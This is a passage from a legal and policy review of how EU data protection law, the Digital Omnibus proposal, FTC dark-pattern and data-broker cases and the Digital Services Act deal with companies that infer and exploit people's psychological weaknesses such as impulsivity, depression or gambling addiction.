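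Conversational systems are harder to test, because each user ends up with a different product. Pi and colleagues argue that it is hard to capture how a person and a system keep adapting to each other with surveys and ordinary randomised trials. They recommend combining long-term studies of users with close observation of how they use the system. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers' tests check whether a model's answer is correct or breaks a rule, but seldom how the conversation affected the user's judgement. It proposes having expert panels and other models rate how well a system preserves a user's independence, then using psychological questionnaires to track people afterwards. Ratings of replies are much cheaper to collect than questionnaire responses, but only data on what happens to users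 can show whether the ratings predict harm.

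## From 2016: Data protection law and inferred traits

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. Unlike the consumer-law tests, the GDPR covers what a company does before it makes an offer. It regulates "processing", which means almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including collecting, combining and storing it. A company that computes a psychological score and never uses it has still processed personal data, and must be able to justify doing so.

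Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including guesses about them. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script, the CJEU held that opinions and assessments can be personal data, as facts can.

A case against Austria's postal service shows that the law can apply to an inferred trait before it is shared. From 2017 the company used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic data, for targeted mail. One man was insulted that the company had linked him with a particular party. It had not passed the estimate to anyone, but the Austrian courts still ordered it to stop processing such data about him. On compensation, the CJEU ruled in his case in 2023 that a breach of data protection law does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, but that claimants who prove actual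 harm, including distress, need not show that it was serious.

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things like their health, finances, preferences, reliability or behaviour. Because the definition includes behaviour, it also covers systems that never label a user's weaknesses. Predicting only whether someone will respond to a third message at one in the morning is profiling. Profiling is legal, but companies that do it must follow the GDPR's general principles and a few special rules.

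### What a company has to justify

The GDPR requires personal data to be processed fairly but does not define fairness. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by companies, describes fairness as protection against unjustified harm or disadvantage. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, was more specific in its 2020 guidelines on data protection by design, which told companies not to exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, but they are about as close as European data protection law comes to a general rule against exploitation.

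A company must also collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. A shop needs order histories to deliver goods and handle returns. Before mining them for signs of weak self-control, it has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, what customers would expect and how the new use could affect them. The law also limits how much data a company may use. In a 2024 case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the CJEU held that a company may not target advertising using everything it has gathered about a person, without limits on time and type of data.

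Every use of personal data also needs one of six legal bases. Lawyers at Covington & Burling say on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that targeted advertising typically relies on consent, though a company's "legitimate interests" may be enough in some contexts. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the person's interests do not outweigh it.

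The CJEU made that last step harder in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to stop combining users' account data with records of their activity on other websites and apps unless they consented. The CJEU held that people using a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to process their data for personalised advertising without consent, so their interests override the network's. It also doubted that Meta needed to personalise content to perform its contract with users. In 2024 Ireland's regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million after rejecting its legal bases for analysing members' behaviour and targeting adverts at them. Neither decision depended on psychological weakness, but a company that profiles people to find their weaknesses would have a weaker argument than Meta or LinkedIn did.

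Under the GDPR, anyone can object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop both the marketing and any profiling connected with it. Unlike most GDPR rights, this one has no balancing test. But people have to know about the profiling and then object, and someone who is impulsive or exhausted may be especially unlikely to do so.

Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can also demand that a human review it. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit agency, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A broker that sells psychological scores could therefore be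 responsible for decisions its clients make.

An advert seldom has a significant effect in this sense. But in profiling guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's regulators named the use of a person's known vulnerabilities as one factor that could make an advert's effect significant. Their example was a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans, accepts one and falls further into debt. To illustrate unfair profiling, they described a data broker that sells lists of financially vulnerable people to lenders. They took some of the list names from consumer segments that the US Senate committee's staff had exposed in 2013.

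Before starting processing that is likely to pose a high risk, a company must write an impact assessment. This describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and sets out the risks and safeguards. If the remaining risk is still high, the company must consult the regulator. According to guidelines from 2017, a company should normally write an assessment if two of nine warning signs are present. These signs include scoring people, processing data on a large scale and dealing with vulnerable people, so a company that scores thousands of customers for a psychological weakness would need an assessment. A regulator can demand to see the assessment, which makes it useful evidence of what the company knew, but the company writes it itself and does not have to publish it.

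### Three rulings on sensitive data

Article 9 bans the processing of special-category data unless an exception applies. The closed list of categories covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions, so a seller generally needs explicit consent. Whether an addict can give valid consent is an issue in gambling litigation. The ban applies to an inferred weakness only if it falls into one of the listed categories.

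The first important ruling concerned public disclosure rather than selling. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. One director, known in the case as OT, refused to file. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader can usually infer a person's sexual orientation from it.

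In *OT* (2022), the CJEU ruled that the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR covers data from which someone can deduce a protected trait by comparison or reasoning. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" beliefs or ethnic origin but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might imply a closer link between the data and the trait. The court treated both groups alike because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that reveal someone's state of health, and because legislators had wanted strong protection for all the listed categories.

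In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU extended this to browsing. If a user visits a dating site for gay people or a political party's website, and Meta links the visit to the user's account, that can count as processing special-category data. The court added that it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set.

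In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sued a competitor who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the use of their data. The CJEU held that the orders were health data, because a medicine has known uses and it was enough that there was some probability the customer would take it. The court's adviser had disagreed, because people buy such medicines for relatives or just in case, so an order supports only a hypothetical conclusion about anyone's health. The court also held that national law may let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR, so regulators need not be the only enforcers.

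CIPL, citing *OT*, says the ban now covers data from which a company can infer a sensitive trait "with a sufficient degree of likelihood". The CJEU has never said how likely the inference must be. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argued in 2024 that the approach is unworkable because software can infer something sensitive from almost any personal data. The Facebook likes in the 2013 study are one example. If any statistical link were enough, a list of someone's favourite bands would be special-category data, and nearly every online business would be breaking the law. Courts will probably look for a limit, and the one they choose will decide how Article 9 treats psychological traits.

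The UK kept an amended version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but none of these three rulings binds its courts. In its guidance, the UK regulator has put more weight on whether an organisation deliberately draws a sensitive inference.

### Depressed, addicted or impulsive

A label that reads "probably depressed" almost certainly falls under Article 9, because the GDPR's definition of health data expressly includes mental health. After *Lindenapotheke*, the label is covered even though it is only a probability, and after *Meta*, it is covered even if it is wrong. It is also covered if the company inferred it from innocuous data. The regulators' 2018 guidelines give the example of inferring someone's state of health from their food shopping. The law is less clear if a company never infers the label and holds only records that would support it, such as the hours at which someone uses their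 phone.

"Compulsive gambler" very likely falls under Article 9 too, because the World Health Organization classifies gambling disorder as an illness. But a betting company may label the same customers "high value" or "likely to deposit after a loss". It could argue that these labels describe spending, and that many rich, healthy people spend heavily. A regulator would then want to know how the company built the label. If the company trained a model on customers who had banned themselves from gambling, the label contains a good deal of information about addiction, whatever its name.

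"Impulsive" probably falls outside the list, because it is a personality trait that everyone has to some degree, and the list does not include personality. The best counter-argument is that the trait predicts a disorder. In the invented shopping app, high scorers are far more likely than other users to be compulsive buyers, and the World Health Organization's classification mentions compulsive buying among impulse-control disorders. Even so, most high scorers do not have the disorder, and the app's score is linked to it only by a correlation. In each of the CJEU's three cases, the data pointed to the protected trait through their ordinary meaning, as a medicine points to an illness. A court that accepted the correlation would have trouble excluding other data that correlate with protected traits, such as a user's favourite bands.

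The app's owner would therefore escape the ban but still have to comply with the rest of the GDPR. It would probably claim a legitimate interest in marketing, but that claim should fail because customers do not expect a shop to time its offers by their weak self-control. It would also need an impact assessment and would have to stop scoring anyone who objected. A customer who got into debt might argue that the late-night offers were automated decisions with a significant effect, but that case would be harder to win. Unlike a consumer authority, the data protection regulator could order the company to delete the scores before it sent any offers, and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

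The boundary is hard to defend on psychological grounds. Horiuchi gives the example of an employer who receives a score for an applicant's emotional stability. The score might come from a wearable device that records neural signals or from the applicant's old posts, and the law may treat the two very differently although the applicant faces the same judgement. Some jurisdictions have passed laws specifically on neural data. A non-binding UNESCO recommendation of 2025 asks governments to consider treating any data that allow inferences about mental states as sensitive. If they did, an impulsivity score would have a good chance of qualifying.

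CIPL objects to legal categories built on vulnerability because companies would have to collect and infer more about people to work out who is vulnerable and when. This is a serious problem for a rule that requires companies to treat vulnerable customers differently, but much less of one for a rule like Article 9, which a company can obey by not making the inference.

### The right to reasonable inferences

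In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued in the *Columbia Business Law Review* that European law protects inferences about people far less than the data used to make them. They called inferences "economy class" personal data. People can see and correct the information they have given a company, but have much less power over the company's conclusions about them, which are usually what affects them.

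Their argument relied heavily on two CJEU rulings. In a 2014 case about residence permits, the court held that applicants could see the personal data in their files but had no right to the official's legal analysis, because data protection law is not a means of checking whether a decision is right. In *Nowak*, the court interpreted personal data more broadly, but added that an exam candidate could not use the right of correction to change a wrong answer. Wachter and Mittelstadt inferred that someone a model wrongly labels unreliable might be able to correct an input, such as an old address, but have no way to dispute the label. Companies could also invoke trade secrets to avoid explaining how they reached the label.

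They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy, damages a reputation or is hard to verify, and is also used to make important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

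Some lawyers replied that existing law already protects people more than this account suggests. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions, so people can dispute an unfounded one. In guidelines on access finalised in 2023, the EDPB told companies to disclose inferred data such as credit scores and the results of personalisation. In 2025 the CJEU held that a customer turned down for a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the check had used her data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. The three rulings on special-category data have also removed some of the doubt people had in 2019 about whether sensitive inferences fall into that category.

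These replies weaken the claim that people cannot find out about inferences or correct them, but they hardly affect the argument about purpose. Correction is of little use to someone whose weakness a company has identified accurately. Horiuchi makes a similar distinction between a false inference and a true one that someone exploits. The second of the three explanations Wachter and Mittelstadt would require therefore matters most here, because a company would have to explain why it is acceptable to use a customer's impulsivity to time a sale. It is also the vaguest, since Wachter and Mittelstadt leave regulators and courts to decide what is acceptable. A regulator could ask much the same question today under the fairness principle or when weighing legitimate interests, but the company would not have to answer it in advance for each high-risk inference.

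### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, including the GDPR. A draft that leaked earlier that month would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. This change would have undone much of *OT* and removed many inferences of depression or addiction from the ban. The Commission dropped it before publishing the proposal.

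It did propose narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the person. A broker holding a device number tagged "likely depressed" might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, removed this change early on. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed its removal and that of a proposed restructuring of Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council's final negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, also keeps the existing definition. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

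The most important part for inferred traits is a new exception to Article 9 for AI. Large training sets often contain health or other sensitive data that the developer did not want, and the exception would allow such "incidental and residual" processing. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May that the October position has replaced, would have required developers to take steps to avoid collecting sensitive data and to erase any they found. If erasure was impossible or would take disproportionate effort, they would have had to protect the data from further use. The exception would not cover sensitive data needed for the purpose of the processing, or what users type into a chatbot.

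A company that set out to detect depression could not use this exception. A company whose model maximises sales is a harder case. Its purchase records include medicines, which are health data after *Lindenapotheke*, and the model may learn from them who is ill or anxious even if nobody designed it to. The company's intentions are irrelevant under *Meta* but would matter under the exception, which, according to a note from the Council of the EU, should apply only where the company "does not aim to process" such data. The more a company leaves the finding of weaknesses to its model, the stronger its claim that the sensitive data were incidental. Regulators could answer that the company has to keep such data out of the model. The EU's data protection authorities asked for more clarity about the scope of the exception, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification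 Omnibus*.

Other changes are smaller. Under the May text, a company could automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could have made it. A single EU list would replace the national lists of processing that needs an impact assessment. If psychological scoring were on that list, it would need an assessment anywhere in the EU.

None of this is law yet. In June 2026, a joint draft report from two European Parliament committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Ranking*, by noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members tabled to the privacy provisions. Negotiations with the Council cannot start until Parliament adopts a position, which Rudl reported was due in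 February 2027. That date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, a news item of 7 December 2026 from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

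## From 2018: Dark-pattern cases and unfair-practice enforcement

Consumer regulators have mostly dealt with what appears on the screen, while data protection regulators ask whether a company may infer something about a person. Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for an interface design that deceives or manipulates users into choices they did not intend. Regulators took more interest after the Norwegian Consumer Council reported in 2018 on how Facebook, Google and Microsoft steered people towards weak privacy settings. The cases since then have produced large payments and revealing internal documents, but nearly all concern designs that were the same for everyone.

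A design that is the same for every user can still harm susceptible people most. In experiments published in 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults an identity-theft protection plan. About 11% accepted on a neutral screen, 26% when the screen used mild dark patterns and 42% when it used aggressive ones. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild versions.

### Epic Games and accidental purchases

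Fortnite, a video game with more than 400 million registered users, is free to play. Its maker, Epic Games, earns money by selling costumes, dance moves and other virtual goods, which players buy with a currency called V-Bucks. In December 2022 the FTC alleged that the shop's design led people to buy things by accident. On phones, the preview button was very close to the purchase button. On a PlayStation controller, the button that previewed some items bought others. One press completed a purchase, with no confirmation screen. Epic also saved credit cards by default, so children could buy V-Bucks on a parent's card without the parent's consent.

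The FTC alleged that Epic had engaged in an unfair practice by charging people without their "express informed consent". Under this theory, the FTC had to prove that Epic had charged people for things they had not agreed to buy, but not that the layout had overpowered anyone's judgement. It also objected to Epic locking the accounts of players who disputed charges with their card companies.

Much of the evidence came from Epic's own records. The company had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Employees had asked for a confirmation screen, but Epic refused, partly because it would reduce "impulse purchases". A designer who had put the refund link in an obscure place reported that no player in the latest round of testing had found it. He asked whether to make it easier to find, and a superior replied that "it is perfect where it is at".

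Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds, and the order forbids it to use dark patterns to get consent to charges. It paid another $275 million to settle a separate children's privacy case. Because Epic settled, no judge ruled on the FTC's theory. The theory also has a gap that matters for inferred vulnerability, because someone who presses the right button on an impulse they regret a minute later has probably consented, unlike someone who presses the wrong button. Epic evidently expected a confirmation screen to stop some impulse purchases too, but the FTC's case did not depend on them.

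### Amazon Prime and the "Iliad"

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and other benefits, and the case got as far as the fourth day of a jury trial. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Amazon obscured Prime's cost and automatic renewal during checkout, and that the button for declining Prime read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It also reports that to cancel, customers had to go through a process Amazon called "Iliad", after Homer's poem about a long war. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in that process.

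The main legal basis was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. For subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels, it requires online sellers to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A violation is treated as breaking an FTC rule, so it can lead to civil penalties.

In documents that came out before the trial, Amazon staff called the business of driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted enrolment "an unspoken cancer", according to the FTC. The FTC also alleged that executives slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier, because those changes hurt profits.

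Five days before the trial, Judge John Chun held that Amazon had broken the Act by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that he also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague. The jury was to decide the remaining questions, including whether customers had consented and whether Iliad was simple enough. But Amazon settled in September 2025, before the jury reached a verdict, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. The refunds would average about $43 for each of the 35 million people the FTC thought were affected. Willkie (2025) notes that Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

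Amazon now has to show a clear button for declining Prime, state the terms during enrolment and let people cancel by the method they used to join. These changes apply to the interface and don't limit how Amazon decides which customers to approach or what it offers those who are wavering.

### The cancellation rule

In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule that would have applied similar duties to nearly all subscriptions. An earlier draft would also have stopped sellers from pitching special offers to a departing customer who had not agreed to hear them, but the FTC dropped that provision from the final rule. It was the part most relevant to personalised persuasion, because a company with records of a subscriber's habits can use them to tailor its last offer.

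A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's entire click-to-cancel rule in July 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025), the judges said they did not endorse unfair subscription practices but found that the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis legally required for rules with large effects. The decision revived the original 1973 rule, which covers only plans like the old book clubs, where a seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer refuses.

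The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking in March 2026. Its notice contains no draft text and asks whether a new rule is needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) predicts that an amended rule will take years. In the meantime, the 2010 Act still applies. Bode's *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On* (2026) reports that New York City has also adopted its own cancellation rules.

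### When the product is an inference

Data brokers sell information about people's character, which the dark patterns alleged against Epic and Amazon did not require. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that selling some of this information was itself an unfair practice.

In an earlier case, filed in August 2022, the FTC sued Kochava, an Idaho company that sold location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices. A buyer could see that a particular phone had been to an addiction clinic or a domestic violence shelter. White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data* reports that Judge Lynn Winmill dismissed the complaint in May 2023 because the FTC had not alleged a "significant risk" of concrete harm, but let the agency try again.

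The judge allowed the FTC's amended complaint against Kochava to go ahead in February 2024, holding that an invasion of privacy can itself be a substantial injury. He also held that the FTC did not have to show that anyone had already misused Kochava's data, because the harm caused by sales of similar data made harm from Kochava's likely. This may be the most useful American ruling on inferred vulnerability, because the unfairness test otherwise focuses mainly on financial loss. But he was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, and the parties settled before trial.

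Besides selling raw locations, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla used them to group people into lists. A phone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps pass on along with the time and the phone's coordinates. A broker draws a virtual boundary around a building or an event, collects the identifiers of the phones inside it and names the list. According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), Mobilewalla built lists of pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers. It took some of its data from the instant auctions that decide which advert a person sees, keeping the details in each bid request even when it lost the auction.

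Most of the counts against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla concerned collecting, keeping or selling location data, but each complaint also had one about inferences. The FTC's *Gravy Analytics, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes the count against Gravy as "unfairly selling inferences about consumers' sensitive characteristics". Gravy had based one list on attendance at a cancer charity run. The count against Mobilewalla was for unfairly targeting people based on such characteristics, including medical conditions.

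Of the American cases, these come closest to treating an inference as unlawful in itself. But the FTC alleged harm from exposure, and from the stigma, discrimination or violence that might follow. It did not allege that a buyer had used a list to sell more to people with a weakness. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, mentioned gambling addiction in her statement on Mobilewalla, but as something a foreign government could use for blackmail.

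The orders are also narrower than those two counts. They ban the use or sale of data linked to listed sensitive places, such as psychiatric hospitals and addiction clinics, and require the companies to check that people consented to the collection of their location data. The listed places do not include casinos or payday lenders. Gravy's categories had included "sports betting enthusiast", and under the order the company could apparently still build that category from casino visits if it could show consent.

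### Ferguson's objection

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson backed the two settlements but voted against the inference counts. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the law limits how a company gets data but not what it concludes from them. For example, a private investigator may not trespass or plant a camera, but may watch someone enter a hospital, conclude that the person is ill and sell that conclusion to a client. Ferguson also thought any list of sensitive characteristics would be arbitrary. The FTC's list included attending a political protest, which is a public act, and left out gun ownership, which many Americans consider private.

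His point about the list is good. The same difficulty arises under the GDPR, whose closed list covers depression but probably not impulsivity. The comparison with an investigator is weaker, because an investigator follows one person for one client, while a broker can label millions of people who have never heard of it and sell the labels to whoever pays.

Ferguson accepted that other laws can forbid particular uses of an inference, such as refusing someone a job because of an inferred race. He also wrote that companies need adequate consent for the conclusions they draw, just as they do for the underlying data. This would be a demanding rule if courts took it seriously, because few people who let a shop keep their order history have agreed to let it estimate their self-control.

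The disagreement matters more now because Ferguson became the FTC's chair in January 2025. Days earlier, the FTC (2025) had made the Gravy order final by a 5–0 vote, so the inference count remains on the record as an allegation. The Kochava settlement of May 2026 is closer to his view. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Kochava and its subsidiary may not sell or disclose data about sensitive places, except to provide a service the person requested and with their express consent. The order doesn't forbid the companies to use the data themselves. Its list of sensitive places is also shorter than the Gravy order's, omitting prisons and union offices.

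In Notice & Comment's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, the former federal officials Stephanie Nguyen, Robin Moore and Seth Frotman call the lack of a ban on use a serious gap. A broker can sort people into categories and decide what offers or prices they see without selling the categories. That seems right, and it describes most systems that model vulnerability, because a shop or an app normally acts on its own inferences.

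Two definitions in the Kochava order are more helpful. The first excludes consent that a company got through an interface that impairs "user autonomy, decision-making, or choice", which extends the idea behind the dark-pattern cases to data collection. The second requires a disclosure to be clear to reasonable members of the target audience when a sales practice targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill. This resembles the European group standard.

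StateScoop reports that state privacy laws often regulate the data companies collect and sell but not what they infer from it. California is an important exception, because its privacy statute counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends" or "predispositions", among other things. Californians can therefore ask to see these inferences, but the statute does not forbid companies from making them.

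### Prices set for one person

A seller can also use what it infers to charge someone more. In 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to explain the pricing tools and advice they sold. In January 2025 its staff published early findings that such tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned baskets. As a hypothetical example, the staff described a shop that identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. They did not establish how often sellers charge people different prices for the same thing. Ferguson voted against releasing the findings, and after he became chair the FTC closed the accompanying public consultation.

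Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display this notice next to it: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued, arguing that the notice was compelled speech that would mislead shoppers, but a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in October 2025.

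Customers cannot learn from the notice which data the business used or whether they are paying more than other people. The law also applies only to prices, so it does not require disclosure from a seller who charges everyone the same amount but makes each offer when the person is least likely to refuse.

### European action against games

Video games fall largely outside the EU's Digital Services Act, as Goodwin points out, so national consumer authorities have handled most complaints about them under the 2005 Directive. The Dutch authority fined Epic Games €1.125 million in May 2024, again over the Fortnite shop. It objected to phrases such as "Get it now" because the Directive's annex bans directly urging children to buy. It also found that countdown timers misled players, since some items stayed on sale after the timers ran out. Epic disputed the findings and said it would appeal.

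The Dutch authority could establish both points from the shop itself. The ban on direct appeals to children applies in all circumstances, so the authority did not have to show that the appeals had led any child to buy something. To check the timers, it could compare the time displayed with the date an item actually disappeared.

In March 2025 a network of European consumer authorities, coordinated by the Commission, took action against the Swedish company behind Star Stable, an online horse-riding game popular with children. The network alleged that the game's advertising directly urged children to buy, that time limits pressured them, and that the company explained its virtual currency poorly. It gave the company a month to respond. It also published principles for all games that sell virtual currencies. One of them asks designers to respect players' different vulnerabilities, but the principles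 are not binding and do not explain how designers should identify those vulnerabilities.

In January 2026, Italy's competition authority opened two investigations into Activision Blizzard, a games company owned by Microsoft. They concern Diablo Immortal and Call of Duty Mobile, which are free to download and sell items during play. The authority suspects that the games encourage long sessions and spending through repeated messages about rewards and offers that are about to expire, including messages sent to players' phones when they are not playing. It is also examining how the company gets consent to commercial profiling. When it announced the investigations, the authority did not say that the messages vary with a player's weaknesses.

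The Dutch and Star Stable cases protect children because of their age, which the Directive names as a cause of vulnerability. No one has to infer that a horse game has young players. These decisions are much harder to apply to an adult who is susceptible for a reason that only a model has detected.

### Proving what only one person saw

An investigator can prove most of a conventional dark-pattern case with a screenshot. In 2019, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago automated the search with software that visited about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns. This works because the websites show the software roughly what they would show a customer. A personalised system, however, may show its most harmless version to a new account with no history.

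Comparing real users is better, but it often doesn't show why their results differ. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, published a test in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries on Instacart, a delivery service. Some paid as much as 23% more than others for the same item from the same shop. Instacart replied that the prices came from randomised tests and did not depend on personal data. The volunteers could not check this, because random pricing and pricing based on personal data can produce identical screenshots. Instacart ended the tests later that month.

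In the invented shopping app, a screenshot of the late-night message would show a real discount and a real countdown. Neither the Dutch finding about false timers nor the FTC's argument that Epic's customers had not consented would apply. An investigator who collected screenshots from ten random users would have about an even chance of missing the late-night version, because only 6.5% of users get it. With 45 users, the chance of seeing it would be about 95%, but the screenshots still would not show why the app had chosen the users who received it.

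The company's logs contain a natural experiment. Users who score 79 and 81 for impulsiveness are almost alike, but the first group gets the morning email and the second gets the late-night countdown. If 9% of the first group buy and 12% of the second, the late-night countdown probably caused the difference. Comparing all high scorers with all low scorers could exaggerate the effect, because impulsive people may buy more whatever message they receive. Comparing users near the cut-off reduces this problem but gives little evidence about the effect on people who score 98. A purchase is not in itself an injury, so the authority would also need records of returns, refunds and unpaid bills.

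A system that never calculates a score gives a regulator no cut-off to use. But many systems that learn by trial and error keep giving a small share of users random offers to test whether something else works better. If the company records which offers were random, a regulator can compare them with the offers the system chose. The system's objective is also evidence of what the company wanted. An instruction to maximise purchases within ten minutes, with no penalty for returns, would show this about as clearly as an email would.

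That kind of evidence may have to replace the emails. In the Epic case, a designer hid the refund link and a manager approved. Software that tests a thousand positions for a link and keeps the one with the fewest refunds can reach the same result without anyone writing an email that a regulator could quote. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent under the American unfairness test, so it can still win without such an email. But a jury is harder to persuade without one, and companies are probably less inclined to settle.

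The FTC can demand documents and data before it sues, and European consumer authorities can require information from traders and make test purchases under a false identity. But regulators have to know what to ask for, and experiment logs may no longer exist by the time someone complains. Regulators can sometimes find leads in patents. In 2017 Activision patented a method of matching players in online games to encourage purchases, for example by pairing a novice with an expert who uses an item the novice might want. Activision said it had not used the method in any game. Players could not have checked this themselves, because an opponent chosen to encourage a purchase would look like any other.

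### Who has alleged it, and what the FTC does now

Of these cases, Mobilewalla is the closest the FTC has come to alleging personalised exploitation, but the injury was exposure. The criminal case against Epsilon involved both a model of susceptibility and real losses, but the charge was fraud. Gambling companies face the most direct allegations. Baltimore, for example, sued DraftKings and FanDuel in 2025, claiming that they used customers' data to identify problem gamblers and encourage them to bet.

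The FTC's current consumer work is mostly about prices, subscriptions and false claims. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* lists federal actions from early October, including cases over hidden fees on cars and contact lenses and letters warning 24 health care companies about incomplete pricing. The contact-lens retailer also allegedly failed to explain how to cancel a subscription. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) observes that location data collected without adequate consent remain a priority. The FTC's main current work on emotional influence is an inquiry into companion chatbots.

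A case that ended in August 2026 gives some idea of the FTC's approach to profiling. Cox Media Group and two other firms had sold "Active Listening", an AI marketing service that supposedly targeted adverts using conversations picked up by people's devices. The FTC charged the firms with deceiving the businesses that bought the adverts by selling a service that did not do what they claimed. It finalised orders requiring them to pay a total of $930,000 (FTC, 2026).

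## From 2020: The Digital Services Act and addictive-design cases

The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, and it has applied in full since February 2024. It covers online platforms that store and publicly display what users post, such as social networks, video apps and marketplaces. Part of the Act bans manipulative interfaces, much like those targeted in the dark-pattern cases. The largest platforms must also study how their whole service affects people and reduce the harm. The Commission has relied on that duty to act against addictive design, features such as endless scrolling or streaks that encourage compulsive or excessive use.

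### Rules for ordinary platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its second paragraph excludes practices covered by the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. This exclusion removes much of the article's use against systems that exploit inferred vulnerabilities, although the ban seems well suited to them because it doesn't refer to an average consumer or list vulnerable groups.

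How much Article 25 still prohibits depends on what "covered" means, which the Act does not specify. If it means anything within the scope of either law, Article 25 adds little, because the Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive treats even the decision to keep scrolling through a feed as a consumer decision, and nearly all personalisation uses personal data. If it means only what those laws prohibit, Article 25 could prohibit manipulation that both of them allow.

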